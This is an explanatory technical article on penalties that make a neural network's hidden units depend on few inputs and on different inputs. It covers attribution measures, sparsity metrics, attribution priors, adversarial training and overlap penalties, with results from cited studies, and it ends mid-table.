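# Training neural networks whose units have sparse, non-redundant input attributions

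## Background: hidden units, input attributions and training penalties

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. It takes in a list of measurements, passes them through one or more intermediate stages and outputs a prediction, such as a patient's risk of dying or the digit in an image. The intermediate stages consist of hidden units. To understand how a network makes its predictions, researchers often start by asking what each unit responds to. This is usually unhelpful in an ordinary network, because each unit responds to many inputs and many units respond to the same ones. One remedy is to add a penalty during training that makes each unit depend on few inputs and different units depend on different inputs. Advocates hope that such penalties will produce units that people can understand and improve predictions on new data.

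### Layers, weights and training

The measurements that describe one example are its input features, x₁, x₂ and so on. A hidden layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs, and each unit turns them into a single number. It multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that example:

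hᵢ = σ(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ)

The most common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The next layer takes the resulting activations as its inputs, and the last layer gives the network's output. Without the non-linear function, each output would be a weighted sum of the network's inputs, however many layers the network had.

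Training usually begins with random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples, for instance by the squared difference. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. These steps determine what each unit responds to. Nobody chooses it in advance, so people have to study the trained network to find out.

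### How strongly a unit depends on an input

Gradient descent uses derivatives with respect to the weights. Derivatives with respect to the inputs answer a different question, namely what a unit is sensitive to once training has fixed the weights. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TANGOS*, the paper that introduced a penalty of the kind described above, give as the simplest attribution of unit i to feature j the partial derivative

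aᵢⱼ(x) = ∂hᵢ(x)/∂xⱼ

By a first-order Taylor expansion, increasing feature j by a small amount ε while holding the other features fixed changes unit i's activation by about ε · aᵢⱼ, with an error of order ε². If the attribution aᵢⱼ is zero, a small change to the feature leaves the activation unchanged to first order. The layer's Jacobian is the table of all its units' attributions, with one row per unit and one column per feature. It generally differs from one example to another.

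Two units over three inputs are enough to see this at work:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

For the example input (2, 1, 1), the sums inside the brackets are 4 and 1. The slope of the ReLU is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one, so both units are active and their attributions equal their weights, which are (2, 1, −1) for unit 1 and (1, −1, 1) for unit 2. (The slope is undefined at exactly zero, where *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, follows the usual convention of taking it to be 0.) Raising x₂ by 0.5 raises h₁ by 0.5 and lowers h₂ by 0.5, as the attributions predict. The prediction can fail for larger changes. If x₂ rises by 2, the attribution predicts that h₂ will fall from 1 to −1, but the ReLU stops it at 0.

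On the example (1, 3, 1) the sums are 4 and −2. Unit 2 now outputs 0, and its whole row in the Jacobian is zero. But x₂ still matters to unit 2, because the activation would be 1 if x₂ were 0. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this the saturation problem. Wherever a function is flat, the gradient gives even important features an attribution of zero. Other attribution methods avoid the problem but need more computation.

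### Weights, activations and attributions can each be sparse

Writers on this subject use "sparse" for at least three properties of a network, and the small example is enough to distinguish them. Suppose we add a third unit that takes the other two as input, h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂). When h₃ is active, the chain rule makes its attributions the sum of the rows for h₁ and h₂.

| Input | Activations h₁, h₂, h₃ | Attributions of unit 1 | Attributions of unit 2 | Attributions of unit 3 |
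|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 4, 1, 5 | (2, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| (1, 3, 1) | 4, 0, 4 | (2, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, −1) |

Every weight in this network is non-zero, and every unit is active on the first example. Unit 3 still depends on x₁ alone, because the effects of x₂ and x₃ each cancel across the paths to unit 3. So a unit can have sparse attributions even when the network's weights and activations are not sparse. Whether a unit's attributions are sparse can also depend on the example. On the second example, unit 2 is inactive, so the effects no longer cancel and unit 3 depends on all three features.

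Sparse weights do not guarantee sparse attributions. Removing the connection from unit 2 to unit 3 leaves unit 3 with one incoming connection, but unit 3 still depends on three features through unit 1. A zero weight guarantees a zero attribution only when it removes the last path from the feature to the unit. The guarantee then holds on every input, which is part of the appeal of language models in which training sets most weights to exactly zero.

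Sparse activations leave inactive ReLU units with no attributions, but an active unit may have any number. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011) points out a similar link for units with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any sum into the range from 0 to 1. When such a unit's activation is close to zero, the unit is on the flat left end of the curve, where its derivatives are tiny. Its attributions are then small because it is nearly off, so they are not evidence that it has specialised in a few features.

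### Regularisers and accuracy on new data

A network with enough units can fit its training examples in many ways, most of which work less well on other examples. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) attribute this overfitting to units adjusting to one another during training, so that they work well together on the training data but not on other data. Researchers therefore measure out-of-sample accuracy, which is accuracy on examples that come from the same source as the training data but were held back from training.

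A regulariser is a term added to the loss that favours some solutions over others. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ · R

where R is the penalty and λ sets how much it counts. The two classic penalties act on the weights. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. They differ in how hard they press on a weight that is already small. The pull of the L2 penalty is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks and leaves many small weights behind. The L1 penalty pulls with the same force on a weight of 0.1 as on a weight of 3, which is why it favours solutions with many zeros. In practice plain gradient descent does not land on those zeros. *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) traces this to the corner in the absolute-value function, which has no single derivative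 at zero. One cure is a proximal step: after each ordinary update, the algorithm moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero and stops it there if it would overshoot. The same difficulty arises when the L1 penalty falls on attributions, so "sparse" in that literature tends to mean many values near zero.

Rifai and colleagues note that for a layer with no non-linear function, the sum of squared attributions is exactly the L2 weight penalty. In deeper networks, penalising attributions differs from penalising weights, and Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017) measured the difference in *The Neural LASSO*. They trained networks to predict deaths among intensive-care patients with sepsis from 47 features. Some networks had an L1 penalty on their weights, and others had one on the gradients of their output (more precisely, of the summed log probabilities of the classes). For each network, they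 counted the features whose gradient was at least a tenth of the largest on each example, then averaged the counts.

| Sepsis network | Sum of absolute weights | Features that matter per example |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 740 | 35 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 32 | 27 |
| L1 penalty on gradients | 360 | 20 |

The weight penalty shrank the weights more than twenty-fold and removed 8 features. The gradient penalty removed 15, although it left the weights eleven times larger than the weight penalty did. These figures come from one dataset, but on every dataset where Ross and colleagues compared the two penalties, the weights were smallest under the weight penalty and the features were fewest under the gradient penalty. They also observed that the weight penalty tended to make the hidden units' activations sparse rather than reduce the number of features. Small weights therefore do not guarantee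 that units or outputs depend on few inputs.

Dropout also aims to improve accuracy on unseen data, but it adds no term to the loss. For each training example, it leaves out each hidden unit with probability 0.5, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present. At test time all the units are present, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, Hinton and colleagues report that the best earlier result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropout combined with a cap on each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and randomly leaving out a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. They also found that first-layer units trained with dropout learned simple patterns resembling pen strokes, while the patterns from ordinary training were hard to interpret.

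Readability and accuracy seem to improve together in that case, but this does not carry over to every kind of training. Large language models typically go through their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that in this setting dropout made models worse at predicting text, at a test of grammar and at answering questions. The paper also found that sufficiently large models were easier to edit after training without dropout, and suggests that dropout may cause a network to store several independent copies of a fact. If so, dropout makes networks robust by adding redundancy, which a penalty on overlap between units is meant to remove.

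All of this concerns new data from the same source as the training data. Distribution shift is a change in that source between training and use, and it can make a network that tested well much less accurate. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with realistic shifts in *WILDS*. They trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of held-out images from those hospitals and on 70.3% of images from a hospital absent from the training data. The new hospital's images may also be harder to classify, which could explain some of the gap. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to cope with shifts. All three had lower average accuracy at the new hospital than ordinary training, between 59.5% and 68.4%, although the results varied a good deal from run to run. Higher accuracy on new data from the same source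 is therefore weak evidence of higher accuracy on shifted data, and a penalty designed for shifts may still fail to help.

### Explaining a finished network or training a readable one

Most work on understanding neural networks analyses them after training, for example by altering inputs and observing the output, or by fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour. The alternative is to design a network to be understandable from the start. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, take this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who reserves the word "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly.

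Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that after-the-fact explanations mostly rest on approximations, so they may not be faithful to what the network computes. They add that models that are transparent by construction have historically lacked the expressive power for difficult language tasks, but they think recent designs have narrowed that gap. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report that Rudin doubts that a trade-off between accuracy and readability exists on many datasets.

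Attribution penalties combine a common method for examining finished networks, the partial derivative, with a change to the network itself. Ross and colleagues say they use this existing method of explanation rather than propose a new one, and change the network so that its explanations are shorter. Because the derivative is computed from the network itself and not from a stand-in model, it is accurate about small changes around a given example, but only about those. A short list of features shows what a unit depends on near that example, but a reader still has to work out what the unit does with those features.

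### From double backpropagation to unit attributions

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, penalised input gradients by adding a function of the Jacobian to the loss, so that small changes in the input would not change the output. They had tried the method on character recognition the year before. Researchers have repeatedly reinvented it since, and *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models* (2017) is, by its own account, one of these reinventions. The early aim was stability. In 2017 Ross and colleagues aimed for sparsity, replacing the usual squared penalty with an L1 penalty so that each prediction would depend on few features. From 2019 Erion and colleagues generalised the approach under the name "attribution priors", which covers any differentiable penalty on a model's attributions. These sparsity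 penalties all concerned the network's final output. In 2023 Jeffares and colleagues penalised the attributions of individual hidden units and added a term against overlap between them. They wrote that to their knowledge nobody had regularised such attributions before. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because Rifai and colleagues had penalised the squared derivatives of hidden units in 2011, in auto-encoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input. But they wanted units that stay stable when the input changes slightly, and their penalty does not compare one unit with another.

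## Sparse attributions: what counts as sparse and how to train for it

Training a network towards sparse attributions requires a measure of how sparse a set of attributions is. The obvious measure is the number of features whose attribution is not zero. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) points out that a tiny value adds as much to this count as a large one, so the count's derivative gives gradient descent no information. Researchers use smoother measures instead. The most common one, the L1 norm, measures how small the attributions are as much as how few of them matter.

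### Small is not the same as sparse

Suppose one network's output has attributions (3, 0, 0, 0) to four features and another's has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The first output depends on one feature, and the second depends equally on all four. But an L1 penalty favours the second, because its L1 norm is 0.4 and the first's is 3.

Two other measures rank them the other way round. Let c₁, …, c_d be the absolute values of the attributions to d features, and let c₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ c₍d₎ be the same values in ascending order. Then

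L1 = c₁ + … + c_d

Gini = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / L1) · (d − k + ½) / d

Hoyer = (√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1), with L2 = √(c₁² + … + c_d²)

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. For d features, it is 0 when all have equal shares of the attribution and 1 − 1/d when one has all of the attribution, so its maximum for four features is 0.75. Hoyer sparsity runs from 0 to 1.

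| Attributions | L1 norm | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0.03, 0, 0, 0) | 0.03 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing every attribution by 100 divides the L1 norm by 100 and leaves the other two measures unchanged. Three of the rows have the same L1 norm, 3, although they range from as sparse as possible to not sparse at all. Hurley and Rickard drew up six requirements for a measure of sparsity and checked fifteen measures against them. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. Hoyer sparsity failed the requirement that putting two copies of a vector side by side should not change the result. The L1 norm met only one requirement. It does not change when part of a large value is transferred to a small one, since (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) both add up to 9.

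L1 penalties can still produce sparse solutions because training also minimizes the prediction loss. The penalty shrinks every attribution towards zero, while the prediction loss keeps those the network needs from shrinking too far. The resulting attributions are usually both smaller and sparser, in proportions that depend on the task. Erion and colleagues describe a case where the L1 penalty favours the less sparse model. A model that puts a weight of w on one feature has a higher L1 penalty than a model that puts w/(2d) on each of d features, because the second model's weights add up to only w/2.

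Any claim that attributions are sparse also depends on the features' units of measurement. A network's gradient with respect to age is twelve times smaller if age is recorded in months instead of years. Shrinking one attribution in this way changes the Gini coefficient, although shrinking all of them by the same factor would not. Researchers who penalise gradients therefore usually standardise the features first.

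Sparsity can apply to each example's attributions or to their average over the dataset, and the two best-known sparsity penalties differ on this. The choice matters because the two can give opposite results. If a network uses only the first feature for one patient and only the second for another, the attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each as sparse as possible. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a Gini coefficient of 0, the least sparse value possible.

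### The Neural LASSO

The LASSO is a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its weights. In a linear model these weights are also the input gradients, so the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues carries the idea over to neural networks. Up to a constant, their loss for one example is

prediction loss + λ · Σⱼ |∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log fₖ(x)|

where fₖ(x) is the probability that the network gives to class k. The sum of log probabilities indicates how certain the network is, whichever class it prefers. Ross and colleagues chose it because it worked better in their trials than the gradients of the probabilities themselves.

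They built one dataset to check whether the method finds the right features. Each example consisted of 49 random numbers, with a large offset on one of six indicator features to mark its region. The correct label was the sign of the product of two features, and each region had its own pair. A good explanation of an example should therefore name the two features for its region. The table gives each network's AUC on held-out data, which is the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The brackets show the number of features that mattered per example, counted as in the sepsis comparison above.

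| Dataset (number of features) | No penalty | L1 on weights | L1 on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (49) | 0.943 (8) | 0.961 (5) | 0.994 (2) |
| Sepsis deaths (47) | 0.708 (35) | 0.816 (27) | 0.827 (20) |
| Census income (89) | 0.905 (35) | 0.910 (15) | 0.910 (9) |
| Newsgroup posts (5,000) | 0.900 (4,167) | 0.862 (269) | 0.820 (35) |

On the synthetic data, the gradient penalty recovered the correct number of features and gave the best predictions. This is encouraging, but the task suits the penalty perfectly. The sepsis result is less impressive than it looks because the unpenalised network overfitted so badly that a plain linear model, with an AUC of 0.809, beat it. The ordinary weight penalty also produced most of the improvement, and the gradient penalty's remaining advantage of 0.011 has no reported margin of error.

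The penalty clearly failed in the last row, where the task was to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one by the words they contain. Cutting the number of words that mattered from 4,167 to 35 lowered AUC by 0.08, and Ross and colleagues concluded that sparsity is not a useful assumption for this dataset. Images gave mixed results. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the number of pixels that mattered from 408 to 166 and accuracy from 99.3% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.3% and the attributions hardly became sparser (1,472 pixel values before, 1,432 after).

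Ross and colleagues also noticed in preliminary experiments that the penalised networks were less certain of their predictions. One would expect this from a penalty on gradient size, because a classifier can shrink all its gradients by moving its probabilities closer together, without changing which class it predicts or how many features it uses. The prediction loss limits this shrinkage but does not rule it out. The shrinkage does not distort the feature counts in the table, because the threshold for counting a feature is a tenth of the largest gradient and so shrinks in proportion.

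### Expected gradients and the Gini penalty

Erion and colleagues changed the penalty by replacing the L1 norm with the Gini coefficient and the gradient with an attribution that does not vanish where the function is flat.

Their starting point was integrated gradients, an existing method that compares the input x with a baseline input x′. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance:

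IGⱼ(x, x′) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raised the output. Between the baseline 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an integrated gradients attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the integrated gradients of all features add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. They also do not depend on units of measurement, because rescaling a feature multiplies the distance and divides the gradient by the same factor.

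The baseline is hard to choose. With an all-black image as the baseline, black pixels always receive an attribution of zero, even when they matter. Expected gradients avoid relying on a single baseline by averaging over many drawn from the training data. Computing this average exactly would be slow, so Erion and colleagues estimate it during training by drawing, for each example, a random baseline and a random point on the line between it and the input. A single draw gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many training steps.

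For sparsity, they average the absolute attribution of each feature over the examples, call the result φⱼ, and add to the loss

−λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ |φᵢ − φⱼ| / (d · Σⱼ φⱼ)

The fraction equals twice the Gini coefficient. Making all attributions smaller no longer lowers the penalty, because the sum in the denominator also shrinks. Because the averages are over all patients, the penalty favours a model that uses few features overall, whereas the Neural LASSO allows different features for different patients.

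They tested the Gini penalty on expected gradients by predicting ten-year survival in a US health survey of about 13,000 people, with 118 features per person after encoding. To imitate a study with little data, they trained on 100 people, used another 100 to choose the penalty strength, and tested on the rest, repeating this 200 times with new random samples. The Gini penalty gave higher average AUC and sparser models than every established alternative, including L1 and L2 penalties on the weights, dropout and an L1 penalty on the gradients (p < 0.0001 for every comparison).

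The supplement to the paper reports a t-statistic for each comparison, which is the average difference in AUC divided by its standard error. The Gini penalty on expected gradients beat both an L1 penalty on expected gradients (t = 11.5) and a Gini penalty on ordinary gradients (t = 15.1), so neither the Gini penalty nor expected gradients was enough alone. The closest established competitor was the plain L1 penalty on all weights (t = 4.3). An L1 penalty on gradients did much worse (t = 18.3). This seems to contradict the sepsis result, but Erion and colleagues had adapted that penalty to average over all patients, so they did not test the original Neural LASSO. These t-statistics show how consistent the differences are, not how large. All 200 samples also come from the same survey, so the result is strong evidence only about small samples of this population.

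In the same paper, Erion and colleagues also tested an attribution prior that works against sparsity. They predicted how leukaemia patients' cancer cells would respond to drugs from the activity of the patients' genes, and penalised differences between the attributions of genes known to interact, which spreads attribution over groups of related genes. Predictions for new patients improved significantly, whereas a randomly rewired gene network gave no significant improvement. In *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (Weinberger, Janizek and Lee, 2019), a second network learned to predict each gene's importance from facts about the gene, and the penalty pulled attributions towards those predictions. On a leukaemia task, the average squared error fell from 0.94 to 0.79, compared with 0.84 for an L1 penalty on the weights and 0.92 when random noise replaced the facts. These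 gains seem to come from true information about the problem. The assumption that few features matter is only one kind of information, and it may be false.

A third prior, for images, penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. The size of the attributions was again a problem, because the network could have lowered the penalty by shrinking them all without changing any prediction. Erion and colleagues therefore divided the attributions by their standard deviation first. The trained network was much more robust to noise, but its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 93% to 85%. With a weaker penalty, accuracy fell only to 92.5%, but robustness improved only modestly.

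### The cost of differentiating a gradient

All these penalties make training slower. Ordinary training does one backward pass per step, to find how the loss depends on each weight. An attribution penalty first needs another backward pass, to find the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Training must then differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights.

Consider a network with one unit, f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). When the unit is active, the input gradient is w₁w₂ and an L1 penalty on it is λ|w₁w₂|. The derivative of this penalty with respect to w₁ is λw₂ if w₁w₂ is positive and −λw₂ if it is negative. Backpropagation computes this derivative with a second backward pass that goes back through the first, so the computer has to keep the first pass's intermediate results in memory.

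Computing one extra gradient per training step is practical, but integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 gradients for each attribution. Erion and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as normal. They reported that expected gradients work with a single random baseline per example, at least on images. On the health survey, they used all 100 training patients as baselines.

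Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, found a way to get exact integrated gradients from one gradient. They removed the bias terms from the network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line from the all-zero input to x, so there is nothing left to average and the integral reduces to

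xⱼ · ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

Hesse and colleagues call this X-Gradient. It would fail for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) above, whose flat part exists only because of its biases.

Hesse and colleagues repeated the health-survey experiment with the Gini penalty and 200 random samples. X-Gradient gave a higher AUC than the other attributions that need only one gradient, including expected gradients with a single baseline. Expected gradients needed about 32 baselines to match it and did slightly better with more. They then measured the memory and time needed to train ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with two images per step. Compared with expected gradients using 32 baselines, X-Gradient reduced memory use from 14.57 GB to 4.21 GB and the time per step from 1.12 seconds to 0.0086 seconds, about 130 times faster. An image network may need a different number of baselines, since the number 32 came from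 the survey experiment.

Removing the biases reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The share of images whose correct category was among the network's top five guesses fell from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50, and by less than one point for two older networks. The method also brings back the fixed baseline of zero, so features with values near zero tend to get low attributions whether or not they matter.

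### Adversarial training makes attributions sparse as a side effect

Adversarial training produces sparse attributions without any attribution penalty. It is designed to protect networks against tiny, deliberate changes to the input. At each step, the algorithm replaces every training example with the most damaging version it can find without changing any feature by more than ε.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out why this leads to sparsity in a network with one layer. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let the loss be g(−y · Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ), where g is an increasing function. The most damaging change moves every feature by ε in the direction that hurts, which depends on the sign of its weight. This lowers the score for the correct label by ε|wⱼ| per feature, so the loss becomes

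g(ε · Σⱼ |wⱼ| − y · Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)

The L1 norm of the weights appears even though no one added it. Each weight therefore gives an attacker something to exploit, and is worth having only if its feature is informative enough to compensate. Chalasani and colleagues define the strength of a feature as the average of y · xⱼ, after centring the features between the two classes. They prove that a training step shrinks, on average, the weights of features whose strength is below ε, and that the weights of weaker features shrink faster. The proof assumes that these features are independent of the others given the label, and it covers a single step rather than the end of training.

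Because the norm sits inside g, it pulls only weakly on the weights for examples that the network already classifies with confidence, at least with the usual logistic loss. An ordinary L1 penalty pulls just as hard however well the network fits the data.

The paper also contains an exact equivalence for one-layer networks, but it concerns the stability of explanations and not their sparsity. For a convex g,

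adversarial loss = ordinary loss + max over x′ of Σⱼ |IGⱼ(x, x′)|

where x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x, and IG attributes the change in the loss to the features. In the worst case every feature pushes the loss upwards, so the absolute attributions add up to exactly the damage done by the attack. Training against attacks is thus the same as training for attributions that cannot change much nearby.

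Neither proof covers deep networks, so Chalasani and colleagues tested them experimentally. They measured how much the average Gini coefficient of the integrated gradients rose, and how much accuracy fell, compared with ordinary training.

| Dataset and model | Adversarial: Gini gain | Adversarial: accuracy lost | L1 on weights: Gini gain | L1 on weights: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deep | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
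| Fashion-MNIST, deep | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom, one layer | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase, one layer | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

In the one-layer models, the two methods made attributions about equally sparse, as expected when weights and gradients are nearly the same. In the deep networks, the weight penalty had between a fifteenth and about a quarter of the effect of adversarial training. It also reduced accuracy less on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the comparison in those rows is not perfectly even, but adversarial training did better across the range of penalty strengths that Chalasani and colleagues tried. Together with the Neural LASSO results, this is good evidence that penalising weights is a poor way to get sparse attributions from a deep network.

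A first-order approximation suggests why the effect carries over to deep networks. If every feature may change by up to ε, the output can change by about ε · Σⱼ |∂f/∂xⱼ|. Protecting the network against small attacks therefore amounts to an L1 penalty on its input gradients, which is close to the Neural LASSO. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They let the amount of data and the number of units grow while ε shrinks towards zero. In that limit, training selects, from the classifiers that predict as well as possible, one that minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. The theorem applies to a close variant of adversarial training and requires an L2 weight penalty whose strength scales with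 ε.

The argument depends on the form of the attack. If the rule limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each feature, the L2 norm of the gradient replaces the L1 norm, and the preference for zeros disappears. Lunk and colleagues likewise found that in deep networks, Hoyer sparsity rose with ε when the rule applied to each feature, but neither attacks limited by Euclidean length nor L2 weight penalties increased it. They also reported that the L1 norm of the gradients fell and that more gradients were below fixed thresholds. Both would happen if the gradients had merely become smaller, whereas Hoyer sparsity does not change when all the gradients shrink by the same factor.

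In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training against very weak attacks gave sparser gradients than ordinary training, at about the same accuracy. Stronger attacks made the gradients sparser still but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

### Newer uses of the same ideas

Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used small tabular datasets or image classifiers that are now old. The theory is still developing, as the work of Lunk and colleagues shows, and researchers have applied the measures and penalties in other settings.

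*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies a penalty that ignores scale, the L1/L2 ratio used in the formula for Hoyer sparsity, to sparse autoencoders. These re-describe the activations inside a trained network using a large set of new units, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper compares the ratio with an L1 penalty on the units that the autoencoder sets to zero anyway, those outside the k most active. The L1 penalty left the remaining activations almost unchanged. The ratio concentrated the activity in fewer units, so the autoencoder's reconstructions lost less accuracy when it later ran with fewer active units than in training. However, this penalty makes activations sparse, not input attributions, and a unit that is rarely active may still depend on many inputs.

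Attribution priors have also returned, mainly to specify which features a network should use rather than how many. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) penalises disagreement between a network's attributions and evidence a person has marked as relevant. The paper warns that such agreement does not prove that the marked features cause the network's decision. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) discusses a common method for small language models, in which researchers train a model, compute its integrated gradients and use them as targets when they train again. Any bias in the first model passes into the targets for the second.

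All the attribution penalties in this section act on the network's output, but the output can have sparse attributions even if the hidden units don't, as unit 3 in the earlier three-unit example shows. Making the hidden units sparse requires a penalty on their own attributions. The size of these attributions is even easier to manipulate, because the next layer can reverse any scaling down of a unit.

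## Non-redundant units: three meanings of overlap

A penalty that makes each hidden unit depend on few features can still leave all the units depending on the same ones. If every unit in a layer depends only on a patient's blood pressure, each unit is as sparse as possible, but the layer as a whole carries information only about blood pressure. Researchers therefore also penalise overlap between units. Some measure overlap in the units' attributions, others in their activations or their weights, and the same two units can overlap by one measure but not by another.

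### Attributions, activations and weights

The usual measure of whether two vectors a and b point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the L2 norm, or length, of a. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for vectors at right angles, which mathematicians call orthogonal. Attribution overlap is the cosine between two units' rows of the Jacobian, usually without its sign, and it can change from example to example. Weight overlap is the cosine between the units' incoming weights, which stay the same for every example. Activation overlap is the correlation between the units' outputs over a whole dataset, so it depends on the data as well as on the network.

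| Two units | Attribution overlap | Activation correlation | Weight overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, in data where x₁ always equals x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ = x and h₂ = x², with x symmetric about zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ = ReLU(g₁) and h₂ = ReLU(g₂), where g₁ = ReLU(x₁) and g₂ = ReLU(2x₁) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the units depend on different features but always output the same number. In the second, both units depend only on x, yet their correlation is zero because x² is the same for x and −x. In the third, the units are in the second layer and have orthogonal weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but each takes its input from a first-layer unit that depends on x₁. Attribution overlap and weight overlap agree for active ReLU units in the first layer but can differ in later layers.

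Attribution overlap is a kind of activation correlation. Adding a little independent random noise with equal variance to every feature changes unit i's activation by about Σⱼ aᵢⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is the noise in feature j. The correlation between two units' changes is then the cosine of their attributions. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) uses this fact to train separate models that differ from one another. Unlike this noise, features in real data vary together, which explains the first row of the table, and vary a lot, which explains the second.

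### Orthogonal units can share every feature

The attributions (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) have a cosine of 0, because the four products, 1, −1, 1 and −1, sum to 0. But both units depend on all four features. A penalty on the cosine therefore allows units to overlap completely, as long as the products cancel.

Adding a sparsity term helps keep units from sharing features. The attributions (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) also have a cosine of 0 and the same L2 norm as before, 2, but each has an L1 norm of 2 instead of 4. A vector's L1 norm is at least as large as its L2 norm, and the two are equal only when one feature has all the attribution. If the L2 norms are fixed and there are no more units than features, the orthogonal arrangement with the lowest total L1 norm gives each unit one feature of its own. The L2 norms must be fixed because shrinking the attributions also lowers their L1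 norms. The prediction task may still need units that combine features.

Xie, Zhang and Xing (2017), in *Learning Less-Overlapping Representations*, tested this combination on weights. For weight vectors w₁, …, w_m, let G be the table of their inner products, with Gᵢₖ = wᵢ · wₖ. The penalty is

tr(G) − log det(G) + γ · Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁

The trace tr(G) is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. The determinant det(G) is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. For given lengths, this volume is largest when the vectors are orthogonal. Together these two terms are lowest for orthogonal vectors of length 1, so shrinking the vectors below that length raises the terms' combined value. The last term is an L1 penalty.

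The overlap between two vectors is the number of features they share divided by the number that either one uses. In an experiment with 50 word patterns learned from newsgroup posts with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the orthogonality terms alone left the overlap at 1 however strong the penalty was. The L1 penalty alone reduced it, and combining the two reduced it further.

| Penalty | Accuracy, newsgroup posts | Accuracy, Reuters news | Error, CIFAR-10 images |
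|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 87.2% | 3.89% |
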